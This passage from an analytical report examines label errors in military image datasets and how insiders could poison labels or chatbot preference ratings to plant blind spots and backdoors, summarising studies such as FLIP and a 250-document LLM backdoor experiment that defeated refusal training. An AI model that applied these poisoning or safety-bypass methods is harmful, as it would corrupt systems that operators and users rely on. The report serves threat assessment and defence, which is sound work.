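The term ε/(K − 1) is the same for every class, and the bracket is positive as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K. The most probable class therefore still gets the most labels, and a model that picks the most frequent label makes the same decision as it would with perfect data. *Label Noise* (2024) gives the same limit. With ten classes, up to 90 per cent of the labels could in principle be wrong without changing the decision, because the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

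Labelling errors that consistently run one way shift the point at which the model answers "launcher". Under the matrix above, an object with probability p of being a launcher is labelled "launcher" with probability 0.7p. If the only other possibility is a truck, the model answers "launcher" only when 0.7p exceeds 0.5, so p must exceed about 0.71. It calls an object that is 60 per cent likely to be a launcher a truck, because such an object is labelled "launcher" only 42 per cent of the time. The model still recognises obvious launchers, but if annotators mislabelled 60 per cent of launchers as trucks, "truck" would be the more common label even for the most obvious ones.

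A noise matrix for a whole class can also hide the worst errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 launchers in the running example are under camouflage netting and annotators label all 20 as trucks. The model learns that launchers under netting are trucks, even though the matrix shows that 90 per cent of launcher labels are correct. *Label Noise* therefore sets its condition for each image rather than each class. When an image leaves no real doubt about its class, label errors leave the best decision unchanged only if the correct label is still the most likely one for that image.

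Human annotators often make one kind of mistake more than another. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 geography and environment students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert. In every arrangement they tried, the students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. Six of the students, who had worked on annotation projects for an average of 22 months, did no better than the others.

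The direction of labelling errors can also change with the camera. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, studied 187 annotators, nearly all of them school students, who graded disaster damage to buildings. A committee later changed 25 per cent of their labels for photographs from crewed aircraft and 37 per cent for satellite images. When the committee changed a damage grade, it raised the grade 62 per cent of the time for aircraft photographs and lowered it 56 per cent of the time for satellite images. The committee could have been wrong, since nobody checked its grades against inspections on the ground. Still, an agency that combines the two sources may get errors in opposite directions, and a model could learn to associate the type of camera with the amount of damage.

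### Experiments with radar, text and satellite images

The theory of even noise assumes unlimited examples, which no military dataset has. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, tested it on radar images of ten military vehicle types from MSTAR. They had 2,747 training images, 232 to 299 of each type. In one set of trials, they changed a share of the training labels to a random other class. In another, they changed them only to a similar class, for example by labelling a T-62 tank as a T-72 or the reverse. The test labels stayed correct.

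| Training labels changed | Accuracy, random classes | Accuracy, similar class |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 86.4 per cent | 94.5 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 77.9 per cent | 76.9 per cent |

In ordinary training, random errors in 20 per cent of labels did more damage than the same share of confusion between similar vehicles. A network with only a few hundred examples of each class can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out, and confusing two tanks doesn't affect the labels of other classes. When the share of wrong labels doubled to 40 per cent, though, accuracy fell by a further 17.6 points with similar-class errors and 8.5 with random ones. At that level, the labels for two confused tanks are little better than chance at telling them apart.

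Fu and colleagues then used a training method that flags suspicious labels and replaces them with the model's predictions. At 40 per cent noise, it raised accuracy to 98.1 per cent with random errors and 90.7 per cent with similar-class errors. The higher accuracy with random errors fits the theory, since scattered mistakes leave more of the correct pattern to recover. The experiment did not test a purely one-way error, because T-62s were labelled as T-72s and vice versa.

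A test on text did send each class's errors to a single wrong answer. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a text classifier on 2,818 examples, and with clean labels it was 86.9 per cent accurate. Changing 20 per cent of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing the same share to the most easily confused answer lowered it by 7.4. A simpler classifier based on word counts lost 6.9 points with random errors and 10.1 with confusable ones. Confusable errors were worse for both classifiers, which is the opposite of the radar result at 20 per cent. The damage depends on which wrong labels the errors introduce, how the errors pair up and the number of examples, so an agency cannot predict it from an error rate alone.

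*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, by Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), reports the largest recent experiment on overhead images. The models labelled every pixel instead of drawing boxes, which corresponds to the work annotators do when they outline buildings or flooded land. The team damaged the training labels by shifting them a random distance, making them coarser, distorting their outlines or deleting some objects. Each kind of damage reduced the labels' overlap with the correct ones by the same amount, so that no kind looked worse simply because there was more of it. The team then trained five main models on nine datasets and scored them on undamaged test labels.

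At the more severe of the two main settings, with an average overlap of 0.70, the loss varied greatly between datasets. Models that mapped burned land lost 15.4 points from a clean score of 83.8, and models that mapped land cover in France lost 4.7 from 47.1. The dataset closest to military work shows buildings in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels. Models trained on it lost an average of 11.8 points from 84.2, and missing buildings caused the largest loss.

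Random shifts did the least harm on all nine datasets, partly because they average out to zero, whereas missing objects all bias the model towards detecting nothing. Shifts remained the least harmful error even when Saif and colleagues made them all go in the same direction. An earlier study they cite ranked misalignment as the most harmful error, but it did not make the errors equally severe. Saif and colleagues limit their advice to large areas such as farmland. A three-pixel shift hardly matters for a field, but it moves nearly a third of a ten-pixel vehicle's label off the vehicle.

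Tests with simulated errors may understate the harm that real ones do. The team also trained models on real flawed labels, such as old land-cover maps, for five datasets. On four of them, the real labels did more damage than the most similar simulated errors. Around Chesapeake Bay, models lost 21.4 points with the real labels and 12.1 with the simulated errors. But the real labels there were also less accurate, and the difference almost disappeared when the team compared errors of equal severity, so the amount of error explains that gap better than the kind of error does.

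Whether buyers should pay for fewer but better labels may depend on how severe the errors are in the larger set. For burned land, models trained on a quarter of the images with clean labels beat models trained on all the images with coarse labels by 14.4 points. With milder errors, models trained on the larger, flawed set did better. For land cover in France, the comparison at the severe setting was inconclusive. Two training formulas designed to tolerate bad labels recovered at most 1.2 points of the average loss. The method that worked so well on scattered errors in MSTAR might not work as well on errors like these, which follow the shapes of objects.

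### Why rare classes suffer most

Missing labels can do more harm to a rare class than to a common one. A training set can lose a tenth of its car labels and still have hundreds of thousands left. Losing a tenth of the 160 launchers in the running example would leave 144, and the lost ones may be the only launchers in snow or under netting. One annotator's misunderstanding can also affect the whole class, because when managers divide the work by category, as the xView team did, the same person may label every launcher in an area.

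Mislabelled common objects can make up a large share of a rare class. Suppose a dataset contains a million objects in 60 classes, and only 200 of the objects are launchers. Annotators mislabel 1 per cent of the objects in each class, and the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other 59 classes. They label 198 launchers correctly, but they also mislabel 9,998 other objects, about 169 of them as launchers. Although 99 per cent of all the labels are correct, about 46 per cent of the objects labelled "launcher" are something else.

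A model can learn to ignore many of those 169 mistakes because it also trains on thousands of correctly labelled cars and buildings. It is less likely to ignore mistakes between objects that look alike, such as fuel tankers and launchers. If the dataset contains 500 fuel tankers and annotators label 200 of them as launchers, it will have as many false launchers as real ones, even though these errors affect only 0.02 per cent of the labels.

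Searching for rare objects may also make people see them where there are none. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues had annotators look for the same number of solar panels in two areas, one of 0.15 square kilometres and the other of 4. In the larger area, where panels were sparser, the share of marked panels that were real was about 4 percentage points lower. The share of real panels that annotators found did not differ significantly. Launchers are much rarer than those panels, so the effect could be larger for them, but the experiment did not test objects that rare.

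### When the test labels are wrong

Errors in the test set do not change the model, but they give the buyer a false measure of its accuracy. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of test labels were wrong across ten standard datasets. Correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on those benchmarks, but a military buyer also needs to know how often a model is right before deciding whether to field it.

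Suppose a model that sorts vehicles into two classes is 95 per cent accurate, but 4 per cent of the buyer's test labels are wrong. The buyer scores an answer as correct whenever it matches the label. This happens when the model and the label are both right, but also when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer.

If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the chance that the model and the label are both right is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912. The chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The model therefore appears 91.4 per cent accurate, so the buyer underrates it.

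If the same vendor labelled both the training set and the test set, and the model has learned the vendor's mistakes, the 4 per cent of objects with wrong labels all fall within the 5 per cent that the model gets wrong. The model's answers match the labels on the 95 per cent of objects it gets right and on the 4 per cent that are mislabelled. It therefore appears to be 99 per cent accurate, and the test reveals only one in five of its errors.

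| Per 1,000 test objects | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, label right | 912 | 950 |
| Model wrong, label wrong | 2 | 40 |
| Model right, label wrong | 38 | 0 |
| Model wrong, label right | 48 | 10 |
| Scored as correct | 914 | 990 |

A buyer who compares models this way can reject the better one. A rival model that is 97 per cent accurate, with errors independent of the vendor's, would score 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04, or 93.2 per cent, and rank below the model that appears to be 99 per cent accurate. Even a perfect model would score only 96 per cent. A buyer who knows that 4 per cent of the test labels are wrong should therefore be suspicious of any score above 96 per cent, since a model can exceed that only by matching some of the wrong labels.

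Brodley and Friedl warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that if one mechanism labels all the data, high accuracy on the test set may only show that the model has fitted the systematic errors. The mechanism could be a vendor's training course, an ambiguous rule in the schema or a program that proposes labels. Hiring a second vendor to label the test set helps only if its annotators do not make the same mistakes, as they would if they followed the same bad rule.

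The distortion can be much larger for launchers. Suppose annotators labelled 10 of the 40 launchers in the test set as trucks because they were under netting. A model that learned the same error would find the 30 labelled launchers and appear to miss none, although it had missed a quarter of the real ones. A better model that found all 40 would appear to raise ten false alarms. Random errors, at the 1 per cent rate described above, would mislabel about 34 other objects in the test set as launchers. A perfect model would not detect these as launchers, so the test would show it missing almost half of the launchers.

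Penquitt and colleagues found something similar when they scored detectors against their corrected labels. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels of the KITTI street-scene dataset, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 points. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that can search for objects described in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. The general model had apparently been finding real objects that the original annotators had left out, and these detections had counted as false alarms under the old labels. Not all of the change reflects labelling mistakes, because KITTI's makers had told users to disregard some areas where the new labels include objects. Scores changed much less on COCO, where RT-DETR fell from 52.4 to 47.2.

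### Misses and false alarms in the field

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error with different consequences. When annotators miss launchers or label them as trucks, the model tends to miss launchers. When they mark launchers that aren't there or label tankers as launchers, it tends to raise false alarms. In targeting, a miss may leave a launcher free to fire, and a false alarm may lead to an attack on a civilian truck. A buyer needs the miss rate and the false alarm rate for each important class.

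When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. Suppose a model searches a million new objects that include 200 launchers, finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. It reports 180 real launchers and about 1,000 false ones, so 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong. If bad labels raise the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, analysts have about 1,000 more alerts to reject, even though overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

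Analysts can reject a false alarm if they have time and look critically, but they can find a missed object only by searching the original images. For intelligence work, consistently missing the same kind of object can be worse than missing objects at random because it distorts trends. If the model cannot detect launchers under netting and an enemy covers half of its launchers, the count falls by half, and analysts may conclude that those launchers have left.

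Human reviewers can also miss a model's errors, because people tend to defer to a machine's conclusion even when their job is to correct it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Lawfare blames it for much of what went wrong in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. By its account, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter, and the crew accepted this despite contrary data. That wrong label was on a screen rather than in a training set, but an analyst who receives a false launcher alert faces the same temptation to trust the machine.

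No public investigation appears to have traced a failure of a fielded military AI system to mistakes in its training labels, and the nearest candidates have other explanations. After the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Air Force Times reported that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, citing outdated, human-compiled information in the Maven targeting system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an overlooked note that identified the site as a school, and quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Maven, as saying a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An outdated entry in a target file can be as deadly as a wrong training label, but correcting the training labels for Maven's image models would not have fixed the entry.

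An experimental Air Force targeting model was right closer to 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence implied about 90 per cent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The article discusses how hard it is to get enough pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles from different angles, and does not blame wrong labels. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven, and says its accuracy can drop in deserts where the weather quickly changes the landscape. Unfamiliar conditions could account for all of these problems, but bad labels for the few snowy or wooded images in a training set would produce the same ones.

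Outsiders cannot tell these causes apart, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that labels have done no harm. An investigator would need the training and test sets, and would have to check how annotators labelled objects like the one the model got wrong.

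## How a dishonest annotator could plant a failure

A model's failure would be even harder to explain if someone had mislabelled the data on purpose. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the example of a junior data collector who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service and labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". A model that learns from the picture tends to repeat the mistake. Lohn thought this might be too easy to detect. Researchers have since planted much less obvious faults by changing labels alone, though only in the laboratory.

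### What each person could change

An ordinary annotator can change only the labels on the tasks they receive. In the running example, the 200 launchers are in 50 of the 10,000 image squares, about four to a square. Someone who labels 100 random squares will see two launchers on average, and most such people will see none. A saboteur would need about 30 accounts of this size to mislabel 60 launchers, even if they mislabelled every launcher they saw. One account might be enough if the vendor divides the work by class, as the xView team did, and gives the saboteur all the vehicles.

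A reviewer can do more damage than an annotator, because they see many annotators' work and can approve wrong labels or change correct ones. Someone with access to the vendor's database may be able to change labels without opening a labelling task. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists two ways this could happen: an attacker tampers with the labelling software, or an employee of the data provider edits the label fields. Both leave the original sensor data intact, so an agency that checks its images for tampering will not detect either.

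The firm that supplies the images has the most control. It can alter images as well as labels, or leave out images it does not want the model to learn from. Many poisoning experiments give the attacker this control, so their results do not automatically apply to annotators.

In a smaller group of experiments, the attacker can change only labels. *CIS-BA* (2025), on object detectors, describes a customer who outsources only the annotation and also audits the data. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious outside annotator who can view some or all of the dataset. A database administrator might see all of it, but an annotator with 100 of the 10,000 squares sees 1 per cent.

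An insider's motive affects how visible the damage is. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) says that insiders with a grievance tend to make conspicuous errors, while those working for a foreign service, a rival company or criminals plant subtle faults meant to last.

### Degradation, blind spots and backdoors

A saboteur might want to make the model worse at everything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this model sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect, because performance tests show the decline. It also takes many wrong labels. In the radar experiment on MSTAR, the model was still 86.4 per cent accurate after researchers changed 20 per cent of its training labels at random. In a dataset of a million objects, that share would be 200,000 labels.

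A targeted blind spot takes far fewer wrong labels. The model fails on one class, or one kind of object within a class, and works normally on everything else. With a backdoor, the model classifies launchers correctly unless they carry the trigger, such as a painted pattern, in which case it classifies them as trucks.

Testing a model on correctly labelled images can reveal a blind spot. Military testers would probably notice if a model failed completely on one class, according to *AutoDetect*, a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). The same tests would usually miss a backdoor, because the test images would not contain the trigger.

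Suppose a saboteur labels 60 of the 200 launchers "truck". That is 30 per cent of the launchers but only 0.006 per cent of the dataset. If annotators already mislabel 1 per cent of all objects by accident, the overall error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 1.006 per cent.

The harm depends on which launchers the saboteur picks. If the 60 are chosen at random, the effect resembles the one-way accidental error described earlier, and the model answers "launcher" only when the probability of a launcher is above about 71 per cent. If the 60 are all the launchers under camouflage netting, the model learns to label netted launchers as trucks but may still do well on launchers in the open, because its 140 examples of those are labelled correctly.

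If the agency holds back a fifth of the data for testing, about 12 of the 60 will end up in the test set. As with accidental errors that the training and test sets share, testing won't reveal the blind spot unless independent experts relabel the test set.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, say that an attacker can easily make a model fail on ordinary images by corrupting labels alone, but their experiments measured backdoors. The estimates for the 60 launchers are inferences from research on accidental errors, and an actual model might do better or worse.

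### Backdoors that need only labels

Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and giving those images the wrong label. Jha and colleagues showed, with a method called FLIP, that an attacker can also create one by changing only the labels.

FLIP exploits the way each training example slightly shifts a model's internal numbers. Certain genuine images, when given particular wrong labels, shift those numbers in nearly the same direction as doctored images would. The model can then respond to a trigger that appeared in none of its training images.

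The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, meant to make the model classify a truck as a deer.

| Labels changed | Share of training labels | Trucks with the trigger called deer | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 92.4 per cent |
| 150 | 0.3 per cent | 12.4 per cent | 92.3 per cent |
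| 300 | 0.6 per cent | 54.9 per cent | 92.1 per cent |
| 500 | 1 per cent | 87.2 per cent | 91.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 2 per cent | 99.4 per cent | 90.7 per cent |
| 1,500 | 3 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 89.9 per cent |

The attack was weaker in some other settings. With 1,500 wrong labels, a trigger of only three altered pixels worked 29.9 per cent of the time. The wave pattern worked 69.5 per cent of the time on a different type of network, VGG, and 57 per cent of the time on a collection with more classes, Tiny-ImageNet. Simpler ways of choosing the labels, such as relabelling random trucks as deer, needed roughly ten times as many wrong labels.

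An annotator would rarely know which network the customer plans to train. When Jha and colleagues trained a network on labels chosen to attack a related one, the backdoor still worked 98 per cent of the time. The success rate was 40 per cent when they used the labels to retrain only the last layer of a large ready-made model. Developers often start from ready-made models, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

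Two other researchers, Dey and Islam (2026), reproduced the main result in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, with a success rate of 99.7 per cent after changing 3 per cent of the labels. The attack also worked between 94 and 99 per cent of the time on three other pairs of classes, such as dogs and cats. With a small patch as the trigger, it worked only 32.4 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent in the original research. The comparison was unfair because the later test used a patch in one corner of the image and the earlier test used patches in all four.

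Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so an attack on 3 per cent of the dataset mislabelled about 26 per cent of one class. The share in the running example is similar, at 30 per cent of launchers, but that is only 60 labels, and FLIP had little effect with 150. The experiments do not show whether mislabelling a large share of a class would make up for changing so few labels.

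Later work reduced the number of labels an attacker has to change. Xu and colleagues looked for a trigger among features that already vary between images, such as background colour, because a model learns such a feature more easily. On CIFAR-10, they mislabelled 0.5 per cent of the images outside the target class, or about 225. The backdoor worked 97.9 per cent of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the training data, the success rate was still 90.3 per cent.

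Xu and colleagues think FLIP is less practical than it appears. Across six datasets, getting its success rate above 50 per cent lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of more than eight points. They also found FLIP very sensitive to the type of network, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported a gradual decline when the networks differed. The two groups used different datasets and networks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

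Both methods have a practical weakness in war. The attacker must add the trigger while the model is in use, and the researchers did this by editing the digital image. The method of Xu and colleagues also needs the object's true class and a program that redraws the picture. An enemy who could edit images inside a US surveillance system could erase the launcher without a backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues consider such editing unlikely because armed forces protect their systems, and they think a printed patch on a real tank is more plausible.

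A combination of ordinary objects can also be a trigger. Jha and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Kangjie Chen and others, that changes only the labels used to train models that list the objects in a picture. When certain kinds of object appear together, the model misses one of them or reports something that is not there. An enemy could trigger this backdoor by parking the right vehicles side by side.

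Xu and colleagues tested this attack on two collections of everyday photographs, and it worked 87.5 and 85.2 per cent of the time. However, a tester who examined each class would probably have noticed it, because the model's score for the affected class was only about 74. After their own attack the score was 93, which made that attack harder to notice, but it worked only about 70 per cent of the time.

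In the experiment closest to military use, Liezenga and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in an object detector by adding patches to training images of military and civilian vehicles. They succeeded only after poisoning a substantial portion of the data, which made them doubt that the attack was practical. Their attacker controlled the images as well as the labels, and so had more power than an annotator. The dataset was small, so the result is only a first indication. It suggests that success rates from CIFAR-10, where the model only has to name the object in a small picture, may not apply to a detector that must also find the object.

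### Poisoned ratings for language models

People who rate a chatbot's answers could plant a fault in a similar way. Their ratings train a reward model, which guides the language model's training. A dishonest rater could prefer the worse answer whenever a certain phrase or subject appears, and rate honestly the rest of the time.

Suppose the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). Developers commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring A is

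1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If a share q of the ratings favours answer A, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(q/(1 − q)), which is positive only when q is more than half. Dishonest raters therefore need a majority of the ratings on their chosen subject, but those ratings can be a tiny share of the total. Suppose only 50 of 100,000 comparisons concern a particular missile launcher, and dishonest raters control 30 of them (0.03 per cent of the total). Then q is 0.6, and the worse answers score 0.41 higher.

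This calculation makes the attack look easier than it is, because it treats the subject in isolation. A real reward model also learns from the other 99,950 comparisons that accurate answers are better, which should counteract the false ratings. The fault must then survive a second round of training, when the developers adjust the language model. A rater who only ranks answers also has to wait for the right subject to come up, while one who writes the questions can choose it.

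*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites two tests of such attacks. In a 2023 experiment, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted backdoors through the data for a reward model, and a 2024 benchmark, PoisonBench, also found attacks on preference learning feasible. According to Souly and colleagues, neither examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so a buyer cannot use them to work out how many dishonest ratings would be too many.

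### Why 250 documents are not the same as 250 labels

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, are better known for their own experiment, published in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

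The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

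The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

The attacker in these experiments wrote the poisoned text, and so chose both the trigger and the response. Every poisoned document paired the two, and no clean document contradicted the pairing, because the trigger appeared only in the poisoned ones. An annotator who labels images chooses only the labels. The trigger must therefore be something already in the images, and honest annotators may have labelled similar images correctly.

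If the agency adds a million correctly labelled cars to its dataset, the 60 false labels are still 30 per cent of the launcher class, and the blind spot probably remains. If it adds 400 correctly labelled launchers instead, the false labels fall to 10 per cent of the class and should do less harm, especially if some of the new launchers are under netting. The 250-document result supports the view that a small share of the whole dataset can be dangerous, but it does not show that 250 wrong labels are enough to corrupt every image model.

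The result applies more directly to people whom vendors pay to write training text. Scale, for example, advertised for military writing specialists to write questions and answers for language models. Someone in such a job controls both the question and the response. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison public websites.

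Producing gibberish is also a simple fault, and faults more useful to an attacker may need more examples. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not show that any backdoor they planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Hershkovitz cites their paper for the claim that a few hundred samples can create backdoors that persist through fine-tuning, which is more than the experiment showed.

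### What an attacker would have to get right

Changing a label is easy, but the attacker must also know which labels matter and be in a position to change them. Annotators normally receive the schema with the job, but an agency can hide its interest in launchers by asking outsiders to mark only "vehicle". Planting a backdoor takes more knowledge. FLIP became weaker as the attacker knew less of the training data, and knowing the data mattered more than knowing the type of network. Even a tenth of the data, which was enough for one method, is ten times what an annotator with 100 squares would see.

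Annotators also cannot choose which images they label. FLIP selects the most useful images from the whole dataset, and the attack was much weaker when Jha and colleagues selected images at random. Controlling many accounts would help an attacker, and people do sell them, but each extra account gives the platform another chance to notice something odd.

The false labels then have to pass the vendor's checks. In imagery at 30 centimetres a pixel, a reviewer may accept a launcher labelled "truck" as an honest mistake, but a fighter labelled "passenger jet" would look strange. Dey and Islam found a similar difference when they deleted suspicious labels and retrained the model. This almost eliminated the backdoor that made the model classify trucks as deer, but about a quarter of attacks still worked for pairs that look more alike, such as cats and dogs.

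Agencies also retrain their models. New, correctly labelled images will dilute the false labels, and a different network may not learn the backdoor. But if an agency keeps the corrupted labels, each new model will learn from them, as will the models of any other team that reuses them. Once somebody finds and corrects the labels, a model trained from scratch should be free of the fault.

Finally, the attacker may never learn whether the plan worked. An annotator cannot test the finished model, and the agency may never use it. An army that painted a trigger on its launchers would be relying on a fault it could not check. A foreign service with a recruit inside a vendor might prefer to have that person copy images, which provides useful information immediately. False labels may also leave a record of who made them.

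These obstacles make it unlikely that a lone crowd worker could plant a reliable backdoor in a military model. A reviewer or database administrator who relabels launchers as trucks is a more credible threat. That person can change every label in the class, needs no trigger or knowledge of the network, and can pass off each false label as a mistake.

### The public record and the warnings

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone sabotaging the labels of a military model. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four prominent cases, but none involves military labels.

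Two of the four cases were real campaigns. In 2016, Twitter users fed offensive messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it repeated them and the company shut it down. The Pravda network, a group of websites linked to Russia, has placed more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which AI developers use as training text. Researchers demonstrated the other two. One group showed that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of a large web dataset for about $60 by buying expired web addresses. Another corrupted the data used to train a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

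Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. This shows that one person can poison a major commercial model. But like the Tay and Pravda network cases, it involved text that anyone could post online, so none of the attackers had to get a job with a labelling firm or pass a background check.

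In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to covertly poison rivals' military AI and warns that rivals could do the same to American systems. Conti thinks using a compromised engineer inside a rival's programme would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest. Conti writes that using human agents for this "is not hypothetical", but the evidence given is that many Chinese AI students come to the United States and stay, which shows an opportunity for recruitment, not an actual operation.

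Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the method might appeal to governments because they can poison data in peacetime, years before it does any harm, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. White cites no actual case either.

Banerjee and Aarne are more sceptical about the near term. They agree that states are unlikely to spend heavily on degrading AI models at their current capabilities, because AI is not yet central to developing weapons, but they expect this to change as AI becomes more important. Their argument concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. It is less reassuring about Maven, which already helps the US military find targets, because an enemy has an obvious reason to want such a system to miss its launchers.

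The lack of a confirmed case is only limited reassurance, because a successful saboteur would leave labels that look like ordinary mistakes, and an agency that discovered them might classify the finding. But the warnings about sabotage rest mainly on laboratory results and on what states could gain from it, so they don't establish how often anyone has tried it.

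## How bad labels are caught, and what gets through

Most of the checks that vendors and agencies use on labels are designed to catch people who are careless, confused or clicking at random, and who therefore make mistakes throughout the dataset. Someone who deliberately mislabels only one type of object, such as launchers, is much harder to catch.

### Asking several people

The simplest check is to have several annotators label each object separately and keep the answer that most of them give. If three annotators are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

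p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three annotators each label an item correctly with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent, the majority will be correct with probability 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2 per cent. Five annotators would reach 99.1 per cent, at five times the labour cost of one.

If 10 per cent of the workforce agrees to label every launcher "truck", and the vendor assigns three people to each object at random, colluders will fill at least two of the three places on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent, of the objects and so decide the vote. A single colluder can also win if one honest annotator mistakes the launcher for a truck. If honest annotators make that mistake 10 per cent of the time, each vote on a launcher is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the majority is wrong 9.5 per cent of the time. The vote would then mislabel about 19 of the 200 launchers in the running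 example, compared with about six if everyone were honest.

The formula also assumes that honest people make different mistakes. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compared crowd labels with expert answers in six public datasets.

| Task | Labels per item | Average annotator right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals that look alike | 5 | 65.6 per cent | 80.8 per cent |
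| Music genres | 4 | 73.3 per cent | 69.7 per cent |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 83.6 per cent | 89.3 per cent |
| Opinion in film reviews | 5 to 6 | 77.1 per cent | 88.5 per cent |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 82.1 per cent | 91.2 per cent |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 94.9 per cent | 99.2 per cent |

For CIFAR10N, the formula gives 91.5 per cent, very close to the real result. For the sentence pairs, the majority vote of ten independent annotators of that quality should have been right about 99 per cent of the time, but it was right only 89 per cent of the time. Some sentences probably misled most of the people who read them, and adding votes does not correct a mistake that most people make. For music, the majority did worse than the average annotator. That average counts every annotator equally, so a few poor annotators who labelled many clips could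 explain the difference.

Voting does little to reduce missed objects, which are the most common error in the datasets that Penquitt and colleagues rechecked. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues tested two ways for teams of three to label solar panels. In some teams, all three worked alone, and a panel counted if at least two had marked it. In others, one person marked the panels and the other two reviewed the work in turn. The voting teams made fewer false marks, so the share of their marks that were real panels was about 3 percentage points higher. But neither arrangement found significantly more of the real panels than a single annotator. Giving an experienced member two votes did not help either.

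Requiring two annotators to agree can cause rare objects to be missed. If each of three annotators has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a half-hidden launcher, at least two will notice it 78 per cent of the time, but at least one will notice it 97 per cent of the time. An agency that cares about launchers could have an expert review every object that any annotator calls a launcher, instead of letting the other two outvote that annotator. This would also stop two colluders from overruling an honest annotator, though it would give the experts more false alarms to reject.

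### Measuring agreement

Managers can measure how often annotators agree before anyone knows the right answers. A plain percentage is misleading when one class dominates, because two people who label almost everything "truck" will agree most of the time without looking carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

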